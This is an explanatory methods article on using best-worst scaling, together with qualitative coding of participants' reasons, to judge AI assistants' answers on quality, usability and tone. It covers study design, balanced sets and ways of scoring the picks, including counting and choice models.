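# Best-worst scaling and qualitative coding for judging answers from AI assistants

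## What a best-worst study of AI answers is

Best-worst scaling is a survey method for ranking items. Participants see a few items at a time, usually four, and pick the best and the worst on one criterion. Researchers have used it to study consumer products, health care and the emotional force of words, and some now use it to study the answers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. For example, Popp, Keck and colleagues used it alongside five other ways of collecting human judgments in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* When participants also explain their picks, researchers can sort the explanations into categories, which is called qualitative coding. Both the picks and the explanations are people's opinions, and the main difficulty in interpreting them is telling how much they reflect the quality of an answer and how much they reflect only what people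 prefer.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare four AI assistants on household advice. The researcher asks each one how to get candle wax out of a wool coat and shows the four answers, called a set, on one screen. The assistants' names are hidden so that a participant's opinion of a company does not affect the judgment. If the criterion is usability, the participant reads all four answers, picks the easiest to follow as the best and the hardest to follow as the worst, and writes a sentence or two explaining why. The participant might write that answer B gives the steps in order, while answer D is too long and never makes clear where to start. The next screen shows a new question and four new answers.

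Jordan Louviere, who invented the method, treats "best" and "worst" in *Introduction and overview of the book* as a metaphor for the ends of any subjective scale, so the same task would work with the tallest and shortest of several people. He also distinguishes the best item in a set from an acceptable one. If all four assistants recommend washing the coat in boiling water, which would ruin it, one of their answers would still be chosen as best.

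### Rating, comparing pairs and picking the extremes

The most familiar way to collect judgments is a rating scale, on which each answer gets its own mark, for example from 1 to 5. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) list several problems with rating scales from their research on how people see faces. Participants avoid the ends of the scale, so the marks fall within a narrower range. Some participants give the top mark to the best item they are shown, while others save it for a better one they can imagine. Participants don't have to distinguish between the items and can give them all the same mark. To mark consistently, they also have to remember their earlier marks.

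Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013) describe in *An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling in Marketing* how average ratings often barely differ when people rate the importance of several factors without having to trade one off against another. The same is likely to happen with AI answers, because most current assistants write fluent, competent prose and a participant can reasonably give four decent answers a 4 each. Ratings do have the advantage that four marks of 1 would show that every answer was bad, which comparing the answers with one another could not do.

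In a paired comparison, the participant sees two answers and picks the better one instead of rating each on a scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone used this format in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927) to measure how serious people thought various crimes were. He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, and they underlined the more serious offence in each pair. If the two seemed equal, they had to guess. Thurstone then used the proportion of students who chose one offence over another to calculate how far apart the two were on a scale of seriousness. If 90 per cent of students think crime A is worse than crime B, and only 55 per cent think B is worse than C, then A and B are further apart on the scale than B and C.

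Thurstone cautioned that this scale measured seriousness as the students judged it, and that they might be quite wrong by an objective standard. Similarly, a best pick among AI answers shows which answer people judged best, and they may be wrong. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, another of Thurstone's papers from that year, extended the reasoning to the excellence of handwriting specimens and children's drawings, which is much closer to judging written answers. According to that paper, the first requirement is to specify the attribute that people should compare.

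Comparing every pair in a list of n items takes n(n-1)/2 comparisons, so the 72 marketing journals that Louviere and colleagues wanted to compare would have needed 2,556. Best-worst scaling keeps the forced choice but reduces the number of tasks. Burton and colleagues had participants judge 30 faces in 30 sets of five, where a full paired comparison would have taken 435 pairs. Researchers could also ask for a complete ranking of every set, but *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, describes that as more demanding. Asking only for the best and worst assumes, as Louviere and colleagues state, that people choose the extremes of a set more reliably than they rank the items in between.

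A study of AI answers usually has far fewer items than that, but the reduction is still considerable. Four answers to each of ten questions make 60 pairs but only ten sets. If each answer is 300 words long, a participant who reads every pair afresh reads 36,000 words, compared with 12,000 for the sets. But the participant has to keep four answers in mind at once, which is surely harder than keeping four words in mind. Even for single words and short phrases, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, left open how the mental effort compares with that of rating.

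### Why two picks settle five of six pairs

Four answers, A, B, C and D, make six pairs. A participant who picks B as the best places it above A, C and D, which settles the order of three pairs. Picking D as the worst places A, B and C above it. This settles only two more pairs, because B was already above D. The order of A and C remains unknown.

The same reasoning works for a set of any size n. The best answer beats the n-1 others, and the worst loses to the n-1 others. This counts the pair of best and worst twice, so picking the two settles (n-1) + (n-1) - 1 = 2n-3 of the n(n-1)/2 pairs.

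| Answers in the set | Pairs in all | Pairs settled | Pairs left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 13 | 15 |

With two answers the task is just a paired comparison, since picking the better one also fixes the worse one. With three, the two picks give the full ranking. From five answers upwards the middle of the set grows quickly, and so does the reading, which is a good practical reason to stop at four. (The count of 2n-3 also turns up in Rezaei's "best-worst method" of 2015, a different technique in which a decision-maker first names the best and the worst option and then compares all the others with those two, as *The logarithmic least squares priorities and ordinal violations in the best-worst method* (2023) explains.)

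These pairs are "settled" only in the sense that the participant put the answers in this order on this occasion. Thurstone built a theory on the observation that the same person judges the same pair differently from one occasion to the next. A single set also doesn't show whether B was far better than A or only a little better. Researchers estimate such distances by collecting many judgments and turning the counts into scores.

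### How the method reached AI research

Louviere devised the task at the University of Alberta in 1987 because he was curious what a "bottom" choice would add to the usual "top" one. Tulin Erdem, a doctoral student, was the first to try it, and afterwards she asked him what it was for and how it worked. Louviere had no idea how it worked, but he thought the extra choices could be useful, especially for learning about the less attractive options. A survey in which people pick only a favourite gives very little information about how they rank the items that never win.

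The first major publication, which Louviere wrote with Adam Finn in 1992, measured public concern about food safety. The people they surveyed cared little about it, and by Louviere's account the finding helped to avert a costly advertising campaign to reassure the public. Reviewers at marketing journals rejected the papers that followed, and the method made little progress for the rest of the decade. It spread after 2000, as market researchers took it up because it avoids differences in how people use rating scales. Sawtooth, a software company, built it into a commercial survey package. Health economists tried it on dental care and later on the quality of life of people who receive social care.

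Language researchers adopted best-worst scaling later. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite a handful of earlier projects, the first from 2012. In their own work, online workers picked the most positive and the most negative of four terms at a time, which produced scores for 3,207 words and phrases. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) studies excessive praise in language models. Its annotators saw four sentences of praise at a time and picked the most and the least intense, in 718 comparisons altogether. They judged only intensity, a fairly narrow property, whereas a participant who picks the best of four complete answers weighs accuracy, length, tone and much else at once. The pick alone does not show how much each of these counted.

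### Judging answers and judging features

Researchers can also fill the sets with features instead of answers, as Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026) did in *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*. In the first of their two studies, 414 adults in the United States read a short scenario about anxiety, depression or bipolar disorder. They then judged 24 features of a consultation, such as listening skills or cost, which could apply to a chatbot, an online community or an online clinician. The features were split into three groups of eight. For each group, participants saw six sets of four features and picked the most and least important feature for medical advice in each set.

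On a scale from -1 to 1, clear explanation of medical information scored .46 and the ability to assess symptoms .44, the top two in the group on medical quality. In the group on patient interaction, attentiveness and listening scored highest at .36, while empathy and emotional support scored -.04. Comparing scores between groups is misleading, because participants weighed each feature only against the seven others in its own group. Support beyond the consultation had the highest score of all, .64, but participants weighed it against features such as religious guidance, which few of them thought important, and never had to choose between it and a clear explanation.

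The use of medical jargon got the lowest score, -.80. Participants may have picked it as "least important" because they dislike jargon, or because they do not much care how much of it there is. No participant in this first study read an actual chatbot reply, so the scores describe what people say they want. They do not show whether people would recognise good listening in a reply, or prefer the reply that has it. The second Augsburg study came closer to testing this by asking 268 people to choose between two chatbots that differed on six features, but the chatbots were only described to them.

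Feature studies can be much smaller. *HILL* (2024), which describes a tool that flags possible errors in chatbot answers, had nine participants pick the best and worst of several interface features in each category. Such results help a designer decide what to build, but a researcher has to show people the answers themselves to learn which of four existing answers they find best.

### What the explanations add

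The scores from a best-worst study show which answer won and which lost, but not why. In the wool coat example, two assistants might get the same number of worst picks, one because its answers are too long and the other because its tone is condescending, so their developers would need to fix different things.

Inductive coding is a way to recover such reasons from what participants write. The researcher reads the explanations, gives each idea in them a short label, or code, such as "too long" or "clear steps", and groups explanations that share a code. The method is inductive because the codes come from the explanations, not from a list fixed beforehand. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) asked people for their impression of a chatbot and the reasons for it. The first codes included "useful" and "informative", but also "kind", "friendly" and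 "assertive", which a questionnaire about usefulness alone would have missed.

Researchers already combine choices and coded reasons in studies of AI advice that do not use best-worst scaling. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, counted which chatbot's advice participants chose and coded the rationales they gave. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports on 95 people who chose between AI advisors and explained the choice in their own words. A language model generated 14 codes from their answers. One of the most frequent, "Aligns with my views", applied to 31 of the 95 people. Their reason was agreement with the advisor, but a researcher who saw only their choices could easily have mistaken them for judgments about the quality of the advice.

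## Choosing the questions, the answers and the criteria

### Whose questions

The ranking from a best-worst study depends heavily on the questions asked. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 judgments from LMArena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. About 30 per cent of the questions concerned programming and AI development, a far larger share than most people would ask. The topic also changed the ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for questions about processing and analysing data.

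The LMArena data also included more than 1,000 bare greetings such as "hi there". Visitors picked a winner in 79 per cent of these cases, although replies to a greeting hardly differ and they could have declared a tie. Participants in a best-worst study cannot declare a tie, so a question that every assistant answers equally well still produces a best and a worst pick, and these count as much as any others. A researcher can try the questions out beforehand and drop the ones that get nearly identical answers. But if assistants give nearly identical answers to half of what people ask them, a study of the other half exaggerates how much the choice of assistant matters.

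Researchers can get realistic questions by letting participants ask their own. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a framework in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain used their own questions to compare 28 models, two at a time. Most of the conversations (71.5 per cent) were requests for information, and health was the most common subject. People who ask their own question also know what they wanted from the answer. But if each person in a study with eight participants asked their own question, they would all judge different answers, and the researcher could not tell whether two participants disagreed because of their tastes or because of what they had read.

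A fixed list of questions avoids this. In the pilot for HUMAINE, every participant worked through the same six everyday tasks, including planning a week of meals and following up on a job application. A small study can combine the two approaches by collecting questions from people like the intended users, sorting the questions by type and drawing a few at random from each type. The researcher should also write down what the list represents, such as "household advice for adults who live alone". Ten or even twenty questions about stains would not support conclusions about household advice in general.

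The questions also have to allow answers to differ on each criterion. When HUMAINE participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, they declared a tie 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when they judged the models overall. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely involve these matters. Tone probably has the same problem, since a question about candle wax on a coat gives an assistant less chance to be warm or cold than one about how to tell a child that the dog has died.

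### Which answers

An assistant usually answers the same question somewhat differently each time, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Any single answer is therefore a sample of what the assistant might have written.

To account for this variation, Popp and colleagues gave each of four models the same question in two wordings and collected ten answers to each wording, or 20 per model. They showed participants only the best and worst answers from each model. They chose the best by hand and found the worst by measuring how far each answer was in meaning from a reference answer. The worst answer from one model, Luminous Base, consisted of little more than the letters A to E. This selection suited their purpose of comparing evaluation methods on texts of widely varying quality.

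Hand-picking answers would not suit a comparison of assistants. Suppose that 19 of an assistant's 20 answers are sound and one is garbled. If the researcher shows participants one sound answer and the garbled one, the garbled answer is 5 per cent of what the assistant wrote but half of what participants see. If the researcher picks only the best answer from each assistant, the study measures how good the assistants can be but not how often they fall short of that. Hand-picking also makes the result depend partly on the researcher's taste.

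The simplest remedy is to decide in advance to use the first answer each assistant gives, whether it is good or bad. With ten questions, chance differences between answers partly average out. With only one or two, they don't, and the researcher needs several answers from each assistant to learn anything about it. If participants can read only a limited number of answers, adding questions is usually better than collecting second answers to the same ones, because each new question tests the assistant on another subject as well as providing another sample of its answers.

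Assistants also change over time. Popp and colleagues generated their texts over two months and caution that updates may have altered the models in the meantime. It is safer to collect all the answers on one day, each in a new conversation with memory switched off, and to record the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the settings and whether the assistant could search the web. Petrova and colleagues left the settings at their defaults, while Popp and colleagues adjusted a few, such as the maximum length, as an informed user might. For a study of the answers ordinary people get, the defaults are better, and the consumer app is better still, since companies often add their own instructions to it.

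### Defining quality, usability and tone

Researchers who evaluate generated text often use the same word for different things. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, give the example of three studies of "fluency". In one, the term has no real definition, in another it means correct grammar, and in the third it means grammar and logic together. An earlier survey found more than 200 names in use for only 71 distinct criteria. To find out what a study measured, Belz and colleagues give the question that participants answered priority over the name of the criterion. A researcher should therefore spend more effort on wording the question than on choosing the label.

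They sort criteria into three types. Correctness criteria are based on errors that someone could count, so a text with no errors cannot be more correct. For goodness criteria, such as clarity, more is better, but there is no point at which a text is perfect. For feature criteria, such as simplicity, whether more is better depends on the situation. A simple text is better for a child, but a more complex one may be better for a specialist.

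Quality, usability and tone don't fit neatly into one type each, but the types help in defining them. For the wool coat study, the definitions could look like this:

| Criterion | Question for the best (worst) pick | What counts | What to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Which answer gives the most (least) correct, complete and relevant information? | Correct: its statements are true. Complete: it leaves out nothing the person needs. Relevant: it keeps to the question. | Layout and manner |
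| Usability | Which answer would be easiest (hardest) to follow and act on? | Easy to follow: the reader understands it at the first reading. Easy to act on: the reader knows what to do first and what to do next. | Whether the advice is true |
| Tone | Which answer's manner suits this question best (worst)? | Warmth, formality and confidence | What the answer recommends |

The three parts of quality come from the criteria that Popp and colleagues grouped under "honesty", though the definitions need rewording for participants. Popp and colleagues took several of the definitions from a software company's documentation, and they defined answer relevancy as how relevant "the context provided" was to the question. The context was the source text the models had to work from, so a participant who followed the definition literally would have judged the source instead of the answer.

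Usability depends on the reader as well as on the text. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring guide for explanations in which evaluators establish the task, the audience and the goal before they judge anything. For the coat, the audience could be an adult who has never removed a stain and wants to wear the coat tomorrow. The guide also separates language from content, because language models sometimes write text that reads well but is wrong or misleading. It leaves out "clarity", which the researchers found too vague. "Easy to follow" would be just as vague without the explanation in the table.

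Tone is the hardest criterion to define because it includes warmth, formality and confidence, and more of these is not always better. If the researcher asks which answer is the warmest and which the coldest, participants will probably agree fairly well, but their choices won't show which answer they would rather read. Asking which answer's tone best suits the question does show this, but the result depends more on personal taste. If the aim is to explain people's preferences, it may be worth asking both questions.

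Some familiar criteria are no longer much use. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from thousands of conference papers published between 2020 and 2025. It found that human evaluations of fluency and informativeness had become much less common in studies of dialogue systems, and suggests that this is because the models have improved so much. If all four answers are fluent, participants can do little more than guess which is the least fluent.

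### Where the criteria overlap

Even careful definitions leave cases that belong to two criteria. An answer that omits the step of letting the wax harden before scraping it off is both incomplete and hard to act on. A long digression about the history of wool makes an answer less relevant and harder to follow. Confidence is part of tone, but sounding certain about something doubtful also misinforms the reader. Participants in the study by Popp and colleagues complained about such overlaps.

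A few rules reduce the problem. A missing step counts against quality, while a step buried in the fifth paragraph counts against usability. If an answer states a doubtful claim as fact, the claim counts against quality and the overconfident wording counts against tone. The boiling-water advice from the first example is a good practice item because it can be the easiest answer to follow and still the worst in quality.

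The parts of a single criterion can also conflict. One answer may be correct but leave out a step, while another has every step and one error. Without a rule, some participants will penalize the omission and others the error, and the scores will mix the two. The researcher can tell them that a harmful error outweighs any omission, or ask about correctness and completeness separately. Splitting all three criteria into their parts would require eight pairs of picks per set instead of three, and few participants would make that many carefully.

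Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues found in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts* that participants often ignored or overlooked definitions that appeared only when they moved the pointer over a small icon. After a redesign that let people click to unfold the definitions, two of five still had trouble finding them. With only three criteria, each definition can be shown above the answers, so people don't have to look for it.

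### Why each criterion gets its own choice

Asking people only to pick "the best answer" would hide important differences between criteria, although it would be quicker. In HUMAINE, Grok 3, a model from 2025, ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Someone who wanted help with a difficult problem would draw a different conclusion from those results than someone who wanted a pleasant conversation.

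People asked to rate several qualities separately may still not judge them separately. If a participant likes an answer for its friendly opening, they may also see it as more accurate and easier to use. Psychologists call this spread of a general impression the halo effect. The HUMAINE pilot gives some reason to expect it. The 514 participants rated their conversations on 30 scales, and Petrova and colleagues tested whether the ratings reflected five separate qualities. The estimated correlation between effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, so the analysis could not tell the two qualities apart. Petrova and colleagues concluded that people don't seem to distinguish finely between many such qualities, and reduced the scales to four broad criteria plus an overall winner.

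The pilot doesn't prove a halo effect, however, because a model that reasons well probably is more effective. A best-worst study has the same ambiguity. If participants picked at random, they would choose the same answer as best on all three criteria in one set out of 16 (1/4 × 1/4). If they do so in 12 sets out of 16, either one answer was better on every criterion or participants kept choosing the one they liked. To test which explanation is right, the researcher can include two answers with the same content but different tones. If the warmer version also wins on quality, its tone has influenced how participants judged quality.

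It helps to have participants judge every set on one criterion before starting the next, and to vary which criterion comes first. Giving each criterion to different participants works better because nobody can carry over an earlier pick, although a participant can still judge usability by general liking. Both options require a lot of reading. Reading ten sets of 300-word answers three times would take about two and a half hours. A small study may have to ask all three questions on one screen and accept that a pick on one criterion will have some influence on the others.

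### Blinding, order and length

HUMAINE participants saw the models only as "Model A" and "Model B". In a study with ten questions, the letters should also be reassigned between questions, or participants will start to form an opinion of B. The researcher has to remove any sentence in which an assistant names itself or its maker. Live answers give further clues. HUMAINE participants, for example, could see which model replied faster. Showing saved text removes this clue, but it also means participants can't judge speed, which users care about. People who use an assistant every day may recognise its style anyway, so it is worth asking participants at the end which assistant they thought wrote which answers.

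The order of the answers matters because the first one can become the standard for the rest, which is called anchoring. The human raters in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) saw all items in random order for this reason. Over many participants, random order gives every assistant the same share of the advantage of going first, although people may still favour the first answer they see. With only four participants, chance could easily put one assistant first three times. It is safer to rotate the answers, so that the participants see the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC and each answer appears once in every position.

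Length and formatting are harder to deal with. Style can sway people even when the content is equally good, as Jung and colleagues found for pairs of correct answers to maths problems, which is a reason to make the answers look alike. But Galvan-Sosa and colleagues found that the main cause of poor explanations from language models was a lack of conciseness. If excess length is a real fault, making the answers equally long removes part of what the study should measure.

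Whether to standardise the length and formatting of the answers depends on the purpose of the study. To find out which assistant serves people better, the researcher should leave the answers as they are and display headings and lists as the app would. To find out which one gives better information, the researcher can ask every assistant for about 150 words of plain text. This changes the task, because the assistants have to be brief, but it is better than shortening the answers by hand, which changes their content. In either case, the researcher can easily record the word counts and check later whether the longest answers tended to win.

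### Balanced sets

If a researcher has more answers to one question than fit on a screen, participants have to see them in several overlapping sets. Popp and colleagues arranged eight answers to the question of why their organisation conducts listening tests in 14 sets of four for each of two broad criteria. Such a design is meant to show every answer equally often and to put every pair of answers in the same set equally often.

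The numbers work out as follows. Fourteen sets of four have 14 × 4 = 56 places, so each of the eight answers appears 56 / 8 = 7 times. Each time, it meets three others, which makes 7 × 3 = 21 meetings. Spread evenly over the seven other answers, that is 21 / 7 = 3 meetings with each. This arrangement of the answers A to H satisfies both conditions:

| Set | Its counterpart |
|---|---|
| A B C D | E F G H |
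| A B E F | C D G H |
| A B G H | C D E F |
| A C E G | B D F H |
| A C F H | B D E G |
| A D E H | B C F G |
| A D F G | B C E H |

For example, A and B appear together only in the first three sets of the left-hand column. Without this balance, an answer that happened to appear more often with the weakest texts would be picked as best more often than its quality justified.

Showing all 28 pairs of eight answers would put 56 texts on the screen, the same number as 14 sets of four. But each set settles five pairs, so the sets give 70 pairwise results instead of 28. However, participants read every answer seven times, and by the end they may be recognising texts instead of judging them.

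Most studies of AI assistants use several questions, and each set should then contain answers to only one of them. If a set mixed an answer about a wool coat with one about a tax return, participants would partly be judging which question was easier or more interesting. With four assistants and ten questions, each set holds all four answers to one question. Every assistant appears ten times and is compared with every other assistant ten times, so the design is balanced without further planning.

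With more than four assistants, the researcher can combine the two approaches. For five, the researcher can leave out a different assistant on each of five questions, so that each assistant appears four times and each pair appears together three times. For eight, the researcher can use one row of the table for each question, so that seven questions cover all 14 sets. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for four systems that wrote exam questions about the same texts. An LLM judge compared three of the systems at a time and picked the best and the worst. The organisers repeated this with different groups of three and averaged the ranks.

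### Asking for reasons

Participants should give their reasons directly after making their picks, while the answers are still on the screen. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants gave 750 reasons as they chose between two emails, and 50 reflections on their choices afterwards. Only the reasons given during the choices can be matched to a particular choice.

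The best and the worst pick each need their own question and their own text box. If there is only one box, labelled "Please explain your choices", many people will explain only one pick, or write "too long" without saying which answer they mean. The reasons for the two picks can also be unrelated. For example, one answer may win because it gives the steps in order, and another may lose because it is condescending. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) asked about high and low ratings separately in a rating study, and collected 2,127 explanations of high ratings but only 1,207 of low ones. Best-worst scaling avoids this imbalance if everyone answers both questions, because each set has exactly one best and one worst pick.

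The wording of a request for comments can have a large effect on how much people write. In their first study, Mertsiotaki and colleagues invited comments on the survey, the decision or anything else, and participants used only 18.3 per cent of the comment boxes. In the second study, they asked only how participants had reached their decision. The response rate rose by 130 per cent, and participants wrote 177 words on average instead of 52. However, the new wording may explain only part of the increase, because the second study had only five participants, all of them gave ratings, and the researchers had also redesigned the rest of the page.

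For usability, the two questions could be "What in this answer made it the easiest to follow and act on?" and "What in this answer made it the hardest to follow and act on?" Both repeat the criterion so that participants don't explain what they liked in general, and "what in this answer" encourages them to point to something specific. The questions should not offer examples such as length or layout, because participants would repeat them and the researcher would then be coding the questions' own suggestions. Allowing "I had no clear reason" is also useful, because participants may have no reason for a forced choice between two similar answers.

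With ten sets, three criteria and two reasons per criterion, each participant writes 60 explanations. At a minute each, that is an hour of writing on top of the reading, and the last twenty explanations will probably be short. The researcher can reduce the number to 20 by asking for reasons on only one criterion per set and rotating that criterion between sets.

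## Turning best and worst choices into scores

### Counting the picks

The simplest way to score an assistant is to count how often participants picked its answers as best and as worst. The researcher subtracts the second number from the first and divides by the number of times participants saw the assistant's answers:

best-worst score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

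An assistant that wins every set scores 1, and one that loses every set scores −1.

In this invented example, twelve participants compare assistants A to D on six questions. Each participant sees one set of answers per question, with one answer from each assistant, which makes 12 × 6 = 72 sets for each criterion. On quality, participants pick A as best 30 times and as worst 8 times, so A scores (30 − 8) / 72 = 0.31.

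| Assistant | Quality: best / worst | Quality score | Tone: best / worst | Tone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 / 8 | 0.31 | 12 / 28 | −0.22 |
| B | 20 / 12 | 0.11 | 28 / 10 | 0.25 |
| C | 14 / 20 | −0.08 | 18 / 16 | 0.03 |
| D | 8 / 32 | −0.33 | 14 / 18 | −0.06 |

A leads on quality and comes last on tone. If the researcher averaged the two scores, A would get 0.04, well behind B with 0.18, and A's developers would not learn that they should work on its tone rather than its content. The average also gives tone the same weight as quality, which few people would want in an answer about the dose of a medicine.

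If participants picked at random, each assistant would get about 18 best and 18 worst picks, and C's counts for tone are very close to that. Each pick changes a score by 1/72, or 0.014, so the gap between C and D on tone equals six picks. With only twelve participants, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Large studies can detect much smaller differences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, estimated the smallest difference in positivity between two English terms that people notice. They found that people agreed more often than chance on which term was more positive once the terms' scores differed by about 0.07. But ten people judged each of their 6,414 sets, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold for whole answers.

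Worst choices distinguish between items that are never chosen as best. In an example from Louviere and colleagues, one person compared six destinations for a weekend trip, seeing three at a time. Two destinations were never chosen as best, but one was chosen as worst three times and the other five times.

Some researchers convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 2. *You are an expert annotator* (Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues, 2024) did this for the emotional intensity of tweets, and *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) did it for old descriptions of wildlife. Both used language models to make the picks. On this scale A's quality score would be 0.65, and the midpoint is 0.5 instead of 0, so comparing numbers across studies requires knowing which scale each one uses.

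### The choice model behind the counts

Counting describes the picks but does not explain how they come about. A choice model does this by assuming that each answer has a value, u, on a scale that nobody can observe directly. People choose with some randomness, so an answer with a higher value wins more often but not always. In the "maxdiff" model, which Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, set out formally, the probability that a participant picks answer i as best and answer j as worst is

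P(i best, j worst) = exp(u_i − u_j) / Σ exp(u_k − u_l)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The denominator sums over all ordered pairs of different answers k and l. Four answers give twelve such pairs, because any of the four can be best and any of the other three can be worst.

Take four answers with the values 1, 0, 0 and −1. The twelve possible outcomes fall into five groups:

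| Value of best minus value of worst | Number of outcomes | exp of the difference | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.72 | 10.87 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.37 | 1.47 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The sum is 21.87, so the probability that a participant picks the first answer as best and the last as worst is 7.39 / 21.87 = 0.34. If all four answers had the same value, this probability would be 1/12, or 0.08. The probability that a participant picks the last answer as best and the first as worst is 0.006.

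Over many such sets, participants would pick the first answer as best 59 per cent of the time and as worst 4 per cent of the time, for a score of 0.55. If its value were 2 and the last answer's −2, the first answer would score 0.80. Doubling the values does not double the score, because no score can exceed 1. It is safer not to interpret ratios between scores, since zero marks only the middle of the items compared. This makes it hard to defend Louviere and colleagues' claim that a marketing journal with a score of 1.00 has about twice the perceived quality of one with 0.50.

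To fit the model, the researcher looks for the values that make the observed picks most probable. In the invented example, the probability of all 72 picks on quality is the product of 72 fractions. Multiplying the numerators gives exp(22u_A + 8u_B − 6u_C − 24u_D), where each coefficient is an assistant's best picks minus its worst picks. The denominator is the same in every set, provided that each assistant has the same value for every question. The fitted values therefore depend only on the differences that the counting formula uses. With their average set to zero, the fitted values are 0.49, 0.18, −0.14 and −0.54, which are between 1.6 and 1.7 times the scores.

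Counts and models also agree well in real data. Louviere and colleagues compared the scores for the six weekend destinations with estimates from three statistical models, and a straight line accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the variation. But that comparison covered only six destinations, and counting is not always the most accurate method. *A formal and empirical comparison of two score measures for best–worst scaling* (Marley, Islam and Hawkins, 2016) found that another formula, derived from the maxdiff model, fitted the combined choices better in several data sets. Counting is still enough for ranking four assistants that all appear in every set.

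### When to fit a model

Fitting a model is worthwhile if some assistants faced stronger competition than others. For example, an answer with a value of 0 would score 0.46 in a set with three answers at −1, but −0.46 in a set with three answers at 1. The balanced designs described earlier prevent this uneven competition.

If the sets are unbalanced, weighting the counts corrects for how often each item appeared, but not for which other items it appeared with. In their study of marketing journals, Louviere and colleagues assigned participants to sets at random, so some journals appeared more often than others. They multiplied each journal's picks by the average number of appearances and divided by that journal's own number of appearances. Dividing by the number of times shown, as the best-worst score does, has the same effect.

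Conditional logit regression, a standard way to fit choice models, does account for this because it compares each pick only with the other items in the same set. *Prescriber's Preferences for Digital Health Applications in Mental Health Care*, a survey of general practitioners and psychotherapists in Germany, used it partly because the versions of its questionnaire had slightly different numbers of sets. The assistants still have to be linked through common opponents. If A and B were compared only with each other, and C and D only with each other, no model could put all four on one scale.

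A model can also show how preferences differ between groups of people. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* (Flynn, Louviere and colleagues, 2008) analysed the choices of 55 patients who picked the best and worst features of hypothetical appointments. Simple and more elaborate models gave very similar results for the patients as a whole. When the researchers added patients' characteristics to the model, they found that those whose skin had troubled them badly in the previous week cared much more about a short wait and less about everything else. A study of AI answers might find a similar difference between people who know the subject and people who don't.

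A simpler way to look for such differences is to count each person's choices separately. *Outcome preferences of older people with multiple chronic conditions and hypertension* uses conditional logit as its main analysis but also reports individual best-minus-worst scores, which are easy to compare with people's characteristics. With either method, Louviere and colleagues advise that estimating individual differences reliably requires a larger sample than estimating an average. Splitting twelve participants into six experts and six novices leaves 36 sets of judgments per group, however sophisticated the model is.

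The maxdiff model makes the strong assumption that participants weigh all twelve pairs of best and worst at once. Many people probably pick the best answer first and then look for the worst among the other three. With the values 1, 0, 0 and −1, a model of that process gives a probability of 0.53 × 0.58 = 0.31 that a participant picks the first answer as best and the last as worst, compared with 0.34 under the maxdiff model. The difference is small here, but Louviere and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, each way of choosing requires its own statistical model.

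The model also assumes that people choose equally consistently in every set. This may not be true if one question gets four short answers and the next gets four long ones, since people may read the long ones less carefully. Marley and colleagues describe an extended version with a second number for each set that represents how predictable the choices in it are. A small study would rarely have enough data to estimate that number well.

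The model also assumes that the relative chances of two answers being picked as best do not depend on which others are in the set. Suppose half of participants like concise answers and half like detailed ones, so a concise answer and a detailed one each get half of the best picks. If the researcher adds a near-copy of the detailed answer, the model predicts a third of the picks for each. In practice, the concise answer would probably keep its half and the two detailed ones would share the rest. Two assistants built on the same language model could easily have this effect. Louviere and colleagues leave open how serious such violations are in best-worst data.

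### Why the scores sum to zero

Each set produces exactly one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores sum to zero if every assistant appears equally often. (The rounded quality scores above sum to 0.01, but the underlying counts, 22, 8, −6 and −24, sum to zero.) Unless every assistant scores zero, some will have positive scores and others negative ones, even if all the answers are excellent or all are useless.

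This makes the scores unsuitable for tracking progress. If a researcher repeats the study a year later and all four assistants have improved by the same amount, the scores will not change. If A has improved but the others have improved more, A's score will fall.

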